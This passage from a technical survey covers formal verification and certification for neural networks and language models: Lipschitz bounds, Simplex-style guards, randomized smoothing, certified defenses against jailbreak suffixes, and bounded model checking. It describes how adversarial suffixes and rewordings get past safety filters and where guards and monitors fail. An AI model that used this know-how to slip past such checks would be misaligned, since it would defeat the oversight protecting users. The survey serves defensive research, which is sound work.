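Some properties can be proved without search because the network's structure guarantees them. For example, a ReLU network with no negative weights is monotone, meaning that raising an input never lowers the output. Raising an input cannot lower the sum at any node in the first layer, applying ReLU to a larger sum never gives a smaller result, and the same reasoning applies to each later layer.

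The highest output over a range of inputs therefore occurs where every input is at its highest. Suppose a network sets the dose of a drug that raises blood pressure. Its inputs are the patient's weight, up to 120 kg, and the gap between the patient's pressure and the target, up to 40 units. If the network returns a dose of 9 for 120 kg and a gap of 40, then no patient within these limits receives more than 9. Running the network once on those two values proves this, however many nodes it has.

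However, a monotone network can't represent a dose that should rise and then fall as an input increases. A ReLU network without negative weights is also convex, meaning that each equal increase in an input raises the output by at least as much as the one before, so the dose can never level off after it starts to rise. Other monotone designs avoid this limit, for example by combining minimums and maximums of rising linear functions.

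A developer can instead train an ordinary network and check it for monotonicity afterwards. A Collins Aerospace benchmark in VNN-COMP 2025 includes such checks for networks that predict the remaining life of aircraft parts. The checks cover changes of 5% to 20% from chosen points, whereas a network that is monotone by construction is monotone everywhere.

A Lipschitz bound limits how fast a function's output can change as its input changes. A function f has Lipschitz constant L if |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L · d(x, y) for all inputs x and y, where d is the distance between them. Multiplying together the largest factor by which each layer of a network can stretch a distance gives an upper bound on L for the network. ReLU never increases a distance, so it doesn't increase the bound. Ten layers with a factor of 2 each give a bound of 1,024, which is usually too loose to be useful. Developers therefore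 constrain the layers during training so that each factor is at most 1.

A Lipschitz bound lets a finite set of tests prove something about every input. Suppose the Lipschitz constant L is 2, the input lies between 0 and 1, and a tester tries the 11 values 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1. Every other input is within 0.05 of a tested one, so their outputs differ by at most 0.1. If the highest tested output is 0.8, no output exceeds 0.9. Agarwal's argument that another system could give the same answers on the tests and behave differently elsewhere is much weaker here, because the bound rules out any system whose output jumps between tested points.

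Checking every combination of values is practical only for a model with few input variables. With eleven values per variable, five variables give 161,051 combinations and thirty give about 10³¹. For a classifier with many variables, L, the bound on how fast each score can change, still limits the effect of small changes to a given input. If L is 1 for each score and the winning score leads by 1, no change to the input smaller than 0.5 can alter the classification.

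A Lipschitz-bounded network cannot implement a sharp cut-off. If its Lipschitz constant L is 1, for example, the input must change by at least 1 for the output to go from 0 to 1. If a safety rule needs a sharp cut-off, the developer has to put it in a separate component.

### Decision trees

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. For example, a tree for the same drug might give no dose if the blood pressure is above 90, a dose of 2 if it is between 65 and 90, and a dose of 5 otherwise. Reading the three outcomes proves that the dose never exceeds 5.

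Developers often train a large network first and then train a tree to imitate it, a method called distillation. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) trained trees this way, giving priority to situations where a wrong action does the most harm. They obtained one tree that provably never loses a simplified version of the video game Pong and another that provably stabilises a pole on a moving cart. Both trees performed as well as the networks they imitated.

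These tasks have only a few meaningful inputs, such as the position and speed of a ball. A standard tree compares one input at a time with a fixed number, so it needs many comparisons to approximate even a simple rule such as "act if x is greater than y". A single pixel reveals very little about an image. Distillation therefore suits a controller that receives a few measurements better than one that works from raw images or text.

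### Proofs from interpretability

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how a trained network computes its answers. Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used such explanations to shorten proofs. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of a few numbers. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so a computer can find the exact accuracy by trying them all. The computation required grows very quickly as inputs get longer.

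They explained the transformer's behavior this way: it gives most of its attention to the largest number, then copies that number to the output. A proof based on this explanation bounds how much attention smaller numbers can receive and how reliably the copying works, without running the model on every input. The team compared 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees of accuracy, while a better understanding of the network improved the guarantee for a given proof length.

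The main difficulty came from the parts of the weights that the explanation does not account for. They look like small random errors, but a proof has to cover the worst way they could combine, and this can make the guarantee much weaker. In a large model such errors would pass through many more layers.

Later work extended the method to other kinds of computation. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied transformers that add numbers as on a clock face. They explained the ReLU layer as an approximate integral, with each node contributing one rectangle to the area under a curve, and used this to bound the layer's behaviour without trying every input. In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) proved accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks they trained. Their proof took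 30% of the time needed to try every input.

Each of these networks performs one mathematical task with a known right answer. The proofs also cover only average accuracy, so a network guaranteed to be 95% accurate could still fail on any particular input. Such proofs cannot yet show that a language model never takes a dangerous action.

### Simplex and shielding

The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, combines a capable but unverified controller with a simple verified one. Its designers first identify the recoverable states, from which the simple controller can always keep the system safe. At every step, the system then does the following:

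1. A monitor reads the current state.
2. The complex controller proposes an action.
3. The monitor calculates every state that the action could lead to before the next reading, allowing for sensor errors and disturbances.
4. If all these states are safe and recoverable, the system carries out the action.
5. Otherwise, the simple controller takes over until a proposed action passes the check.

Suppose a cart moves towards a wall at 10 metres per second, and braking reduces its speed by 2 metres per second every second. It needs 25 metres to stop. When the cart is 40 metres from the wall, the complex controller proposes to hold the speed. This will leave 30 metres after one second, so the monitor allows it. Holding the speed for another second would leave only 20 metres, so the simple controller brakes, and the cart stops 5 metres from the wall. A monitor that checked only for a collision within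 the next second would have let the cart continue to 20 metres from the wall, too close to stop in time.

The safety proof is short. The system starts in a recoverable state. At each step, either the check shows that the next state is recoverable or the simple controller keeps the system in a recoverable state. The system therefore stays safe whatever the complex controller proposes, and the proof needs no assumption about how that controller works.

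The guarantee covers one property of the pair. It assumes that the sensors, brakes and timing behave as the model describes, and that the complex controller cannot alter or delay the monitor. It does not show that the complex controller is safe alone. It also does not show that the pair does anything useful, because the simple controller runs all the time if every proposal fails the check.

Shielding applies the same idea to systems with a finite list of states. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2018) compute, before the system runs, which actions are safe. They remove every action that could lead to an unsafe state, count any state with no actions left as unsafe too, and repeat until nothing changes. The resulting shield either gives the learning system a list of permitted actions or replaces any forbidden action the system chooses. The list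 of states has to be small enough for this computation, so designers often use a simplified model of the environment.

### The case for guards

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue for such architectures from experience with aircraft and nuclear plants. Engineers assure critical components by understanding almost completely how they work, which is infeasible for most machine learning. Testing alone cannot make up for this, because showing a rate of one failure per billion hours would take about 115,000 years of operation. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore place as little trust as possible in the AI and rely on simpler guards that engineers can assure by conventional means.

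*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) recommends a guard when a result is difficult to produce but simpler to check. The check does not have to follow everything inside the system. For example, a nuclear protection system monitors a few temperatures, pressures and flows and does not need a detailed picture of the core.

The main example is an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays within a certain part of the airspace. A conventional navigation system can detect when the aircraft is about to leave, and a conventional guidance system can turn it back. Designers can sometimes change the task to make this kind of safeguard possible. For example, an autonomous shuttle bus that runs on its own track doesn't need AI to recognise cars and pedestrians.

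A self-driving car in traffic is harder to guard, because the guard needs data on where other road users are. The dependability report compares several arrangements, five of which appear below. The world model is the system's internal description of its surroundings.

| Arrangement | Assessment by Bloomfield and Rushby |
|---|---|
| AI without a guard | Unassured |
| AI with a conventional backup guard | Assured, if the guard covers the hazards and its interventions are acceptable |
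| AI with a guard that uses the AI's world model | Not assurable, even if engineers verify the guard |
| AI with both of these guards | Assured by the backup, which has to intervene less often |
| AI whose world model combines different perception systems, with a guard that uses that model | Weakly assured |

Using both guards resembles the design of a nuclear plant, where a limitation system is designed to correct problems before the shutdown system has to act. Bloomfield and Rushby do not multiply the failure rates of such layers, because a difficult situation can make several layers fail at once. They claim only that the additional guard reduces the number of emergency interventions.

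The argument is convincing where a simple measurement is enough to identify the hazard, as with the boundary of an airspace. It also works for some AI outputs. If a conventional, well-assured tool can check a schedule or code against its requirements, it does not matter how the AI produced that output. However, the tool may be unable to analyse an unusual design.

### How guarded systems fail

A proof may concern a surrogate instead of the deployed model. The NN4Sys benchmark in VNN-COMP 2025 includes networks that find records in a database. The original application uses several networks in a tree, but many verifiers cannot handle the switch between them, so the benchmark's designers trained a single larger network for the same purpose. A proof about this network does not guarantee anything about the original tree of networks. The same problem arises when a developer verifies a distilled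 decision tree and then deploys the network it imitates.

One remedy is to prove a limit on how far a simplified model can differ from the original network. The LinearizeNN benchmark tests whether the output of a network that steers a taxiing aircraft stays within a given margin of a simple linear model. The best tools proved this for 59 of 60 tasks and found a counterexample for the other. If a safety proof for the linear model allows for the margin, it also applies to the network. But this network includes an image generator that replaces the camera, so the result covers generated images and not necessarily real ones.

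The safeNLP benchmark shows a similar gap for language. A language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a small verified network classifies them. The benchmark's designers suggest using such networks to filter the inputs of larger systems. The proofs cover boxes of numbers around known sentences and their rewordings. Nobody has verified the language model that produces the numbers, so a new wording with the same meaning may land outside every box.

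A guard can also lack information about the harm. If it uses the same world model as the AI and that model omits a pedestrian, the guard will approve a path through the pedestrian. In Arizona in 2018, an Uber test car's sensors detected a woman 5.6 seconds before the car hit and killed her. The system kept changing her classification between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and never determined where she was going. A guard that relied on the predicted paths of other road users would have had no basis for intervening.

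Separate sensors help only with hazards they can detect. Bloomfield and Rushby mention tests in which automatic emergency braking had some effect on rear-end collisions but none on sideways collisions at junctions. Autonomous taxis in San Francisco have obstructed emergency services without hitting anything, and a collision guard would not detect that kind of obstruction.

Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that guards built into general-purpose language models cannot give assurance. When a user asks a model to rewrite a text, the guard may be unable to determine whether the user wants help with a foreign language or is hiding plagiarism. They also argue that language models have no real model of the world. Other researchers dispute this, but the difficulty remains either way because the request need not reveal its purpose. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend that developers let people who build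 specific applications, and who know more about the setting, add their own guards.

Finally, the fallback may be unsafe. If the track in the earlier example is wet and braking is half as strong, the cart needs 50 metres to stop and hits the wall at about 6 metres per second, even though the monitor has followed its rule exactly. In San Francisco in 2023, a human-driven car threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise self-driving car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, which is normally a cautious response, and dragged her several metres.

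Aircraft accidents are a reason to examine the fallback as carefully as the proof. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no modern aircraft accident has resulted from software that failed to meet its safety requirements, and they attribute the accidents to earlier mistakes about what the requirements should be. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes involved MCAS, an automatic function that pushed the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. A proof that MCAS followed its specification would not have prevented them.

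Bloomfield and Rushby suggest several backup guards, each for a particular driving situation, and a detector that chooses among them. Braking, for example, may be right in slow traffic but wrong on a motorway. The detector then becomes part of the trusted base, because it can choose the wrong guard even if engineers have verified every one.

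## Restricting the inputs

A developer who cannot shrink or rebuild a model can still prove that it behaves well on a chosen set of inputs. The set might be a range of sensor readings, all images close to a given photograph, or every prompt that fits a template. The proof is useful only if the inputs the system receives belong to the set, so the system also needs a way to check whether they do.

### Interval bounds and branch and bound

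Interval bound propagation is simple enough to work by hand on a small network. An example is f(x) = 0.5 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.1) for x between 0 and 1, where the property to prove is that f(x) is above 0. The property holds because the output rises from 0.5 at x = 0 to 0.6 at x = 0.1 and then stays at 0.6, so it never falls below 0.5. The table gives the interval bounds for the whole range and for each half.

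| Range of x | ReLU(x) | ReLU(x − 0.1) | Bounds on f(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.9 | −0.4 to 1.5 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.4 | 0.1 to 1 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.4 to 0.9 | 0.1 to 1.1 |

For the whole range, the lower bound combines the lowest value of ReLU(x) with the highest value of ReLU(x − 0.1), which gives 0.5 + 0 − 0.9 = −0.4. As with x − x earlier, no single x produces both values, and the bound is too loose to prove that f is above 0. Splitting the range at 0.5 reduces this mismatch and raises the lower bound to 0.1 on each half, which proves that f is above 0 for every x between 0 and 1.

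Proofs that a system has the same property on different sets of inputs can always be combined, even if they use different methods. Together, they cover only inputs that belong to at least one of the sets. For example, a proof for darkened images and another for rotated images do not cover an image that is both darkened and rotated.

Branch and bound automates the splitting. The verifier keeps a list of pieces, which at first contains only the full input set, and does the following for each piece:

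1. Compute bounds on the output.
2. If the bounds prove the property, remove the piece from the list.
3. Otherwise, try some inputs from the piece, and stop if one of them violates the property.
4. If none does, split the piece and put the parts back on the list.

The property holds if the list becomes empty. If time runs out first, the property is still guaranteed on the pieces already proved, and the other pieces belong to the remainder.

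Narrower pieces give tighter bounds. In the example, every piece of width 0.1 has a lower bound of 0.5, so ten pieces are enough to find the exact minimum. But halving the range of every input produces 32 pieces for a network with five inputs and 2³⁰⁷² for one that takes a small colour image. Verifiers for image networks therefore usually split on whether a ReLU node is active or inactive. In the example, only ReLU(x − 0.1) changes state. f(x) is 0.5 + x when this node is inactive and 0.6 when it is active, so two cases are enough to find the exact minimum.

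Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) found in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* that interval bounds can be quite weak for ordinary networks, but become tight if the training objective rewards tight bounds. Their networks set new records for verified accuracy on three standard image datasets.

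### Agarwal's coverage experiment

Agarwal measured how interval bounds loosen as the input set grows. The test network had two inputs, one hidden layer of 32 ReLU nodes and one output. Agarwal trained it to output at least 0.5 whenever both inputs lie between 0.5 and 1, and it reached 95% accuracy on a grid of points. Agarwal applied interval bound propagation to ten nested boxes covering 4% to 100% of this region. The method certified boxes covering up to 49% of the region but none covering 64% or more. For the full region, the lower bound on the output was 0.0002.

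Agarwal presents the refusal as an example of the trilemma, in which a sound and fast verifier must refuse some good systems. The refusal is an example only if the network is good on the full region, which the experiment does not establish. The network was 95% accurate, so it got one grid point in twenty wrong. If any of those points lies inside the region, the property is false there and every sound verifier must refuse the network, including a complete one.

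A violation just inside the region's edge seems likely. The output of a ReLU network changes continuously, so it has to cross 0.5 somewhere between the unsafe points outside and the safe points inside. The property holds only if that crossing lies on or beyond the edge all the way along. The wrong answers could still all lie outside the region, since the training data also included unsafe points. The refusals may have different causes, with loose bounds on the 64% box and a real violation in the full region.

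A complete check could quickly determine whether the property holds. Each hidden node changes state along a straight line in the plane of inputs, and 32 lines divide a plane into at most 529 parts. The network is linear on each part, so its lowest output there occurs at a corner, and a computer can easily evaluate all the corners. Agarwal reports only the interval runs. Those runs treated each box as a single piece, and splitting the boxes would probably raise the certified share wherever the property is true. The 49% figure therefore describes one method on one network and is not a limit on what fast, sound verifiers can certify.

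### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing only requires running the network many times, so it works for much larger models. The tester adds random noise to every pixel of an image, classifies the noisy copy, and repeats this with fresh noise. The smoothed classifier returns the class the network gives most often.

A small change to the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies slightly, and the old and new clouds mostly overlap. A class that wins by a wide margin therefore keeps its lead for some distance, however irregular the network is. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the exact distance for Gaussian noise. In the notation of *Variational Randomized Smoothing for Sample-Wise Adversarial Robustness* (2024), it is

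R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_a) − Φ⁻¹(p_b)).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and p_a and p_b are the probabilities of the two most common classes. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the normal curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28. The radius R is an L2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

Suppose σ is 0.5, the network calls 90% of the noisy copies "stop sign", and the runner-up gets 5%. Then R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.64) = 0.73, and no smaller change to the input alters the smoothed classifier's answer. If the tester knows only that p_a is at least 0.9, the runner-up could have as much as 0.1, and the radius falls to 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

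Cohen and colleagues built a smoothed classifier for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. It gave the correct label, with a certified radius of 0.5, for 49% of test images. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, this radius allows one colour value to change by half its range. If all 150,528 values in a typical ImageNet picture change equally, each can change by only about 0.0013, a third of the smallest step that an ordinary image file can store.

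The certificate is probabilistic because the tester has to estimate p_a from a sample. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) states that the procedure either abstains or returns a class and a radius, and that a returned certificate is correct with probability at least 1 − α. For example, if all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same class and α is 0.001, the tester can conclude that p_a is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of 1.23 for σ = 0.5. Using 100,000 unanimous copies increases the radius to only 1.91.

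The error probability α applies to the random sample. If the sample was representative, the guarantee holds for every image within the radius. A tester who issues 10,000 certificates with α = 0.001 should allow for about ten wrong ones. The certificates apply to an ideal smoothed classifier, whereas the deployed one estimates the majority from a finite sample, which adds a small chance of error. Gaussian noise with the same spread in every direction can certify only a ball around the image, although *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes extensions to other shapes.

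### Sets of prompts

One way to define a set of text inputs is to allow a bounded number of edits to a known prompt, counted in tokens, the words or word fragments that a language model reads. Another is to write a grammar, a set of rules that generates every permitted prompt. A template is a simple grammar, with fixed text and gaps that users fill from lists. The template "What is the usual dose of [drug] for a patient of [weight] kg?" with 200 drugs and 150 weights produces 30,000 prompts, few enough to test one by one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ ways to add 20 tokens to a prompt.

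The number of edits to a prompt is a poor measure of how much its meaning changes. Replacing one word turns "How do I poison a dog?" into "How do I feed a dog?", so a safety filter that flags everything within one substitution of the first question must also flag the second. A larger certified radius can therefore make a filter less useful.

The erase-and-check method in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) provides an early certificate against added tokens. It runs a safety filter on the prompt and on shortened versions of it, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them as harmful. Suppose an attacker appends 20 tokens of gibberish to a harmful request to get it past the filter. The method checks the prompt with the last 1, 2, 3, ..., 20 tokens erased, and erasing all 20 recovers the original request. If the filter flags the original, erase-and-check rejects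 the disguised version, whatever the 20 tokens are.

The proof covers all 10⁹⁴ suffixes, but only for requests that the filter catches when no suffix is added. It does not cover requests that the attacker has reworded, and if the filter misses 5% of harmful requests, it does not cover those either.

The number of times the method must run the filter depends on where the attacker can add tokens. For a 100-token prompt that includes up to 20 added tokens, it needs 21 runs if the additions are at the end, 1,811 if they form one block anywhere, and more than 10²⁰ if they can be scattered through the prompt. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* names running time as the main limitation. Accuracy on safe prompts also falls as the erased length grows, because each extra version checked is another chance of a false alarm. If a filter wrongly flagged 1% of safe texts and its errors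 were independent, 21 runs would reject 19% of safe prompts.

Some certificates also need an assumption about the attack. SmoothLLM, which *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) analyses, makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each, and follows the majority of the responses. The analysis assumes that an adversarial suffix stops working once a certain number of its characters change. If the changes have an 80% chance of disabling the suffix in any one copy, a majority vote over 11 copies has a 98.8% chance of resisting the attack. But the proof does not show that real suffixes are this fragile, and an attacker can search for one that still works after more characters change.

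### Certificates for language models since 2025

Several recent certificates apply to a safety detector instead of the model that writes the answers. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) smooths a detector by randomly replacing tokens in the prompt, then calculates the most an attacker could achieve with a given number of substitutions. On a set of harmful requests, a detector based on GPT-4o had an average certified radius of 2.02 substitutions. A detector based on Llama-3-8B reached 6.41 when the attacker could change tokens only in a region at the end of the prompt. Within these limits the smoothed detector still flags the request, but the certificate does not bound what a model would write if the request got through.

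*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) smooths by randomly deleting all but k of the prompt's tokens. If an attacker has changed 5 of 100 tokens and k is 20, about 32% of the shortened copies contain none of the changes. At k = 50 this falls to 3%, and if the method keeps the whole prompt, the share is zero and no certificate is possible. But a detector that sees only 20 tokens is more likely to misjudge the prompt.

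A certificate can also cover every possible prompt if it bounds something narrower, such as the probability of one particular answer. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) gives such a bound for a system called VALID, which pairs a capable model with a small guide model trained only on text from the permitted subject. The capable model proposes an answer y of N tokens. VALID accepts y only if its probability under the capable model is at most 2^(kN) times G(y), its probability under the guide, where k sets how strict the test is. After T rejected proposals, VALID refuses to answer.

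The system outputs y only if the capable model's probability of writing y is at most 2^(kN) · G(y). With one attempt, the system's probability of outputting y is therefore also at most 2^(kN) · G(y), and with T attempts it is at most T times that. The guide does not receive the prompt, so no prompt can change G(y). For example, if a forbidden answer has ten tokens and the guide gives each a probability of 0.01, then G(y) is 10⁻²⁰. With k = 3 and T = 1, the system produces that exact answer with probability at most about 10⁻¹¹.

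Emde and colleagues tested VALID on medical questions, limiting the probability of each off-topic answer in a test set. The unrestricted model scored 73.4% on a medical benchmark. The certified score was 66.7% with a limit of 10⁻⁵ per off-topic answer and 47.7% with a limit of 10⁻¹⁰.

The limit applies to each answer separately, and a forbidden idea can be worded in a huge number of ways. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that adding the bounds for all of them is infeasible, so their certificate covers only a finite list of answers. They suggest that a service with 10 requests per second could use a limit of about 10⁻⁹ to keep off-topic answers from such a list to about one a year. That limit is low enough for one forbidden answer, but for a list of 1,000 it guarantees only that the expected number is at most about 315 a year.

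*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) instead fixes one prompt and bounds the total probability of acceptable responses. Its branch and bound verifier splits the set of possible responses by repeatedly extending the most likely unfinished response by one token. A fixed program called an oracle labels each finished response as acceptable or not. If the acceptable responses found so far have a total probability of 0.6 and the unacceptable ones 0.25, the true probability of an acceptable response lies between 0.6 and 0.75, because the responses that make up the remaining 0.15 are still unlabelled.

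Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt safe if this probability is at least 0.9, which still allows up to one toxic response in ten, and risky if it is lower. They tested Llama-3.3-70B on 300 adversarial prompts meant to elicit toxic text. BEAVER proved that 279 were risky and one was safe, and could not settle the other 20. The model has about 500 times as many parameters as VGGNet16, the large image network in VNN-COMP 2025, and verification took about two minutes per prompt. But each proof covers only one prompt, one sampling method and responses of at most 32 tokens, with toxicity measured by a single classifier.

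Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, also analyse one prompt at a time, but they prove only a lower bound on the probability of harm, which can show that a model is unsafe but not that it is safe. In one trial they asked a small Llama model for bomb ingredients and counted a response as harmful if it named any of three chemicals. They proved that the probability of a harmful response was at least 6 × 10⁻⁷. Ordinary sampling with the same budget found no harmful response and showed only, with 95% confidence, that the probability was below about 5%.

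If the set of possible inputs is small, a developer can analyse every one. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb, 2026) studies a small transformer that plans how to manufacture a part. Each input describes a part by six features, each with a fixed list of values, so there are exactly 7,840 possible inputs. For each input, the method explores the likely outputs and sets aside the unlikely ones. If plans with a total probability of 0.90 satisfy the requirement, 0.02 violate it, and 0.08 remain unexplored, the true probability of a satisfactory plan is between 0.90 and 0.98. The method can then give the share of inputs for which this probability is at least a chosen value.

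They ran this on all the parts not used for training or validation, for eight versions of the model. One version had 100% test accuracy when it always chose the most likely next step, yet it gave over 9% of its probability to plans that this rule never selects. A user who lets the model choose steps at random, according to its probabilities, would sometimes get one of those plans.

For larger sets, researchers usually certify an average over a distribution of prompts. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) provides a programming language for defining such distributions with graphs and templates. The user draws independent prompts, counts the acceptable responses, and calculates a confidence interval for the probability of an acceptable response. In one test, a model that interprets road images had at least a 90% probability of giving unsafe or wrong responses in scenes with right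 turns in the rain. *C-SafeGen* (2026) gives an upper bound on the risk of unsafe output, and the bound holds with a stated probability. An attacker who can choose prompts may get unsafe output far more often than average.

Wadhwa and colleagues combine both kinds of evidence. They prove a bound for each of 300 prompts drawn from a distribution, then estimate how common risky prompts are. In their privacy test, a prompt was risky if the model would reveal a leaked email address more than 10% of the time. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the adversarial prompts were risky for every model.

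Conversations enlarge the input set further because each turn depends on the ones before it. If every turn has at least a 99% chance of being safe given the earlier turns, the guaranteed probability that all turns are safe is 82% after 20 turns and 37% after 100. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) improves this guarantee by grouping similar turns, and reports a bound about twice as high in one comparison.

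None of these certificates bounds the total probability of a harmful answer for every prompt. Some bound the probability of one answer at a time across all prompts, others bound the total for one prompt at a time, and the rest bound only an average.

### Whether the set contains what arrives

Developers of automated vehicles define an operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is meant to work, such as a dry motorway in daylight at up to 100 km/h. A proof about a neural network needs these conditions in numerical form, so someone has to translate "dry" and "daylight" into ranges of pixel values or a program that generates images. If the translation leaves out low winter sun, the proof doesn't cover it, even though such conditions fall within the design domain. Agarwal considers it harder to ensure that a bounded set covers the inputs met in deployment than to carry out the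 verification.

The size of a set is a poor guide to how many of the arriving inputs it contains. The box that Agarwal certified has 49% of the region's area, but it could contain nearly all of those inputs or almost none. A developer can count how many recorded inputs fall inside the set, though the ones outside may matter most. If a proof for an infusion pump covers heart rates from 40 to 180, perhaps only one reading in a thousand falls outside that range, but those readings come from the patients in greatest danger.

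Certificates around stored examples cover very few of the inputs a model receives later. A new photograph of a stop sign differs from every stored photograph by far more than the radius of 0.5 that Cohen and colleagues certified. Their 49% is an estimate of how the method performs on similar images. A guarantee for a new image requires running the procedure on that image, often with thousands of noisy copies. Even then, the guarantee is only that the label stays the same within the certified radius, and the label may be wrong.

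A certificate for a distribution of inputs can stop applying even if the certified component hasn't changed. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) bounds the error rate of a language model that judges whether another model's outputs are safe. The bound holds for a stated distribution of prompts and a stated generating model. If the developer updates the generating model, the judge receives different outputs, and someone has to recompute the bound.

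### Checking membership at run time

The system can sometimes test exactly whether an input belongs to the certified set. If the set is a box over five inputs, the test takes ten comparisons, one for each upper and lower limit. If a grammar defines the set, a parser can accept or reject each prompt. An interface can make the test unnecessary by letting users choose only from fixed lists, as with the six features in the planner that Spieker and colleagues studied. Adding one free-text field would let users enter inputs outside the set.

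A developer can extend a proof for some inputs to all inputs by adding an exact test for the inputs it covers and a fallback for the rest. Suppose a verifier has shown that the pump's network never sets a dose above 5 for heart rates from 40 to 180 and weights from 50 to 120 kg. The developer adds a check that sends any other reading to a fallback, which sounds an alarm and gives a fixed dose of 2. The combined system never gives a dose above 5 for any reading, because the proof covers the readings that pass the check and all others lead to a dose of 2. As with the guards described earlier, safety still depends on accurate sensors and a safe fallback.

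For attacks on language models, a system often cannot test exactly whether an input belongs to the set, even when the set has an exact definition. The system receives the prompt but not the harmful request the attacker started from, so it cannot count how many tokens the attacker changed. If a certificate has a radius of two substitutions, the system cannot tell whether the attacker made two, which the certificate covers, or three, which it does not.

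Developers who cannot write an exact test often train an out-of-distribution detector, which scores how unusual each input is and rejects those beyond a threshold. Such a detector accepts some inputs it should reject and rejects some it should accept. Emde and colleagues applied a similar score to answers in their medical test. At the threshold that best separated off-topic answers from proper ones, it rejected 99% of the off-topic answers and 1% of the proper ones. At those rates, if 500 of 10,000 answers are off-topic, the system accepts about 5 of them and rejects about 95 proper answers. These rates may not hold under attack, because an attacker can look for inputs that the detector wrongly accepts. Replacing the range check in the pump proof above with such a detector would invalidate the proof, because the detector might accept a reading outside the certified set.

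VALID avoids this problem for its own guarantee, even though it relies on a learned guide. It computes two probabilities and compares them, and the bound on each answer follows from that comparison alone, however poorly the guide models the subject. A poor guide can still give an unsuitable answer a high probability, which makes the bound too loose to help. Emde and colleagues give the example of a chatbot for tax advice, where "Once a year" is a good answer to a question about tax returns. The guide is given only the answer, not the question, so the chatbot might also say "Once a year" to a user who asks how often to shower.

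## Limiting the computation

The proofs so far mostly concern a single run of a model. A pump controller or a software agent runs its model repeatedly, and each output changes what the model receives next. A verifier can often prove that such a system stays safe for 10 or 50 steps even when it cannot prove this for an unlimited number of steps. Some methods extend the proof to every later step. Otherwise, someone has to make sure that the system stops within the proven number of steps or restarts from a state that the proof covers.

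### Bounded model checking

Bounded model checking, which Armin Biere and colleagues introduced in 1999, looks for a violation within a fixed number of steps. An engineer describes the system with three formulas. I(s) is true if s is a possible starting state, T(s, s′) is true if the system can move from s to s′ in one step, and P(s) is true if s is safe. *Functional Reduction to Speed Up Bounded Model Checking* (2025) expresses a violation at step k with a formula of this form:

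I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ ¬P(sₖ)

Here ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". The formula contains one copy of T for each step, so engineers call this unrolling the system k times. A solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true, either finds a sequence of states that leads to a violation or shows that there is none. The checker starts at k = 0 and increases k by one each time the solver finds no violation.

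Suppose a controller halves a temperature's deviation x from its target at every step, while a disturbance w between −0.5 and 0.5 adds to it, so that x′ = 0.5x + w. The deviation starts at 0 and has to stay between −1 and 1. Its size can reach at most 0.5 after one step, 0.75 after two and 1 − 1/2ᵏ after k. After ten steps the maximum is about 0.9990, so unrolling ten steps proves the system is safe for ten steps.

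This does not show that x stays within the limit on step 11. If the limit were 0.9995 instead of 1, the ten-step check would still succeed, but x could reach 0.9995117 on the eleventh step and exceed the limit.

For some systems, checking a bounded number of steps can prove safety for runs of any length. *Semi-Automated Modular Formal Verification of Critical Software* (2024) defines a completeness threshold as a number k such that, if a property holds for the first k steps of every run, it holds for all steps. A traffic light that cycles through four states visits all of them within three steps, so checking three steps is enough. More generally, *Linear Encodings of Bounded LTL Model Checking* gives the length of the longest run without a repeated state as an upper bound on the threshold for this kind of property.

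That run can be far too long to unroll. A 32-bit counter takes about 4.3 billion steps to cycle through its values, and *Counterexample-Guided k-Induction Verification for Fast Bug Detection* (2017) reports that fully unrolling a program's loops often takes an impractically large number of steps. In the temperature example, the range of x widens at every step, so no number of steps covers every value x can reach.

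### Invariants and k-induction

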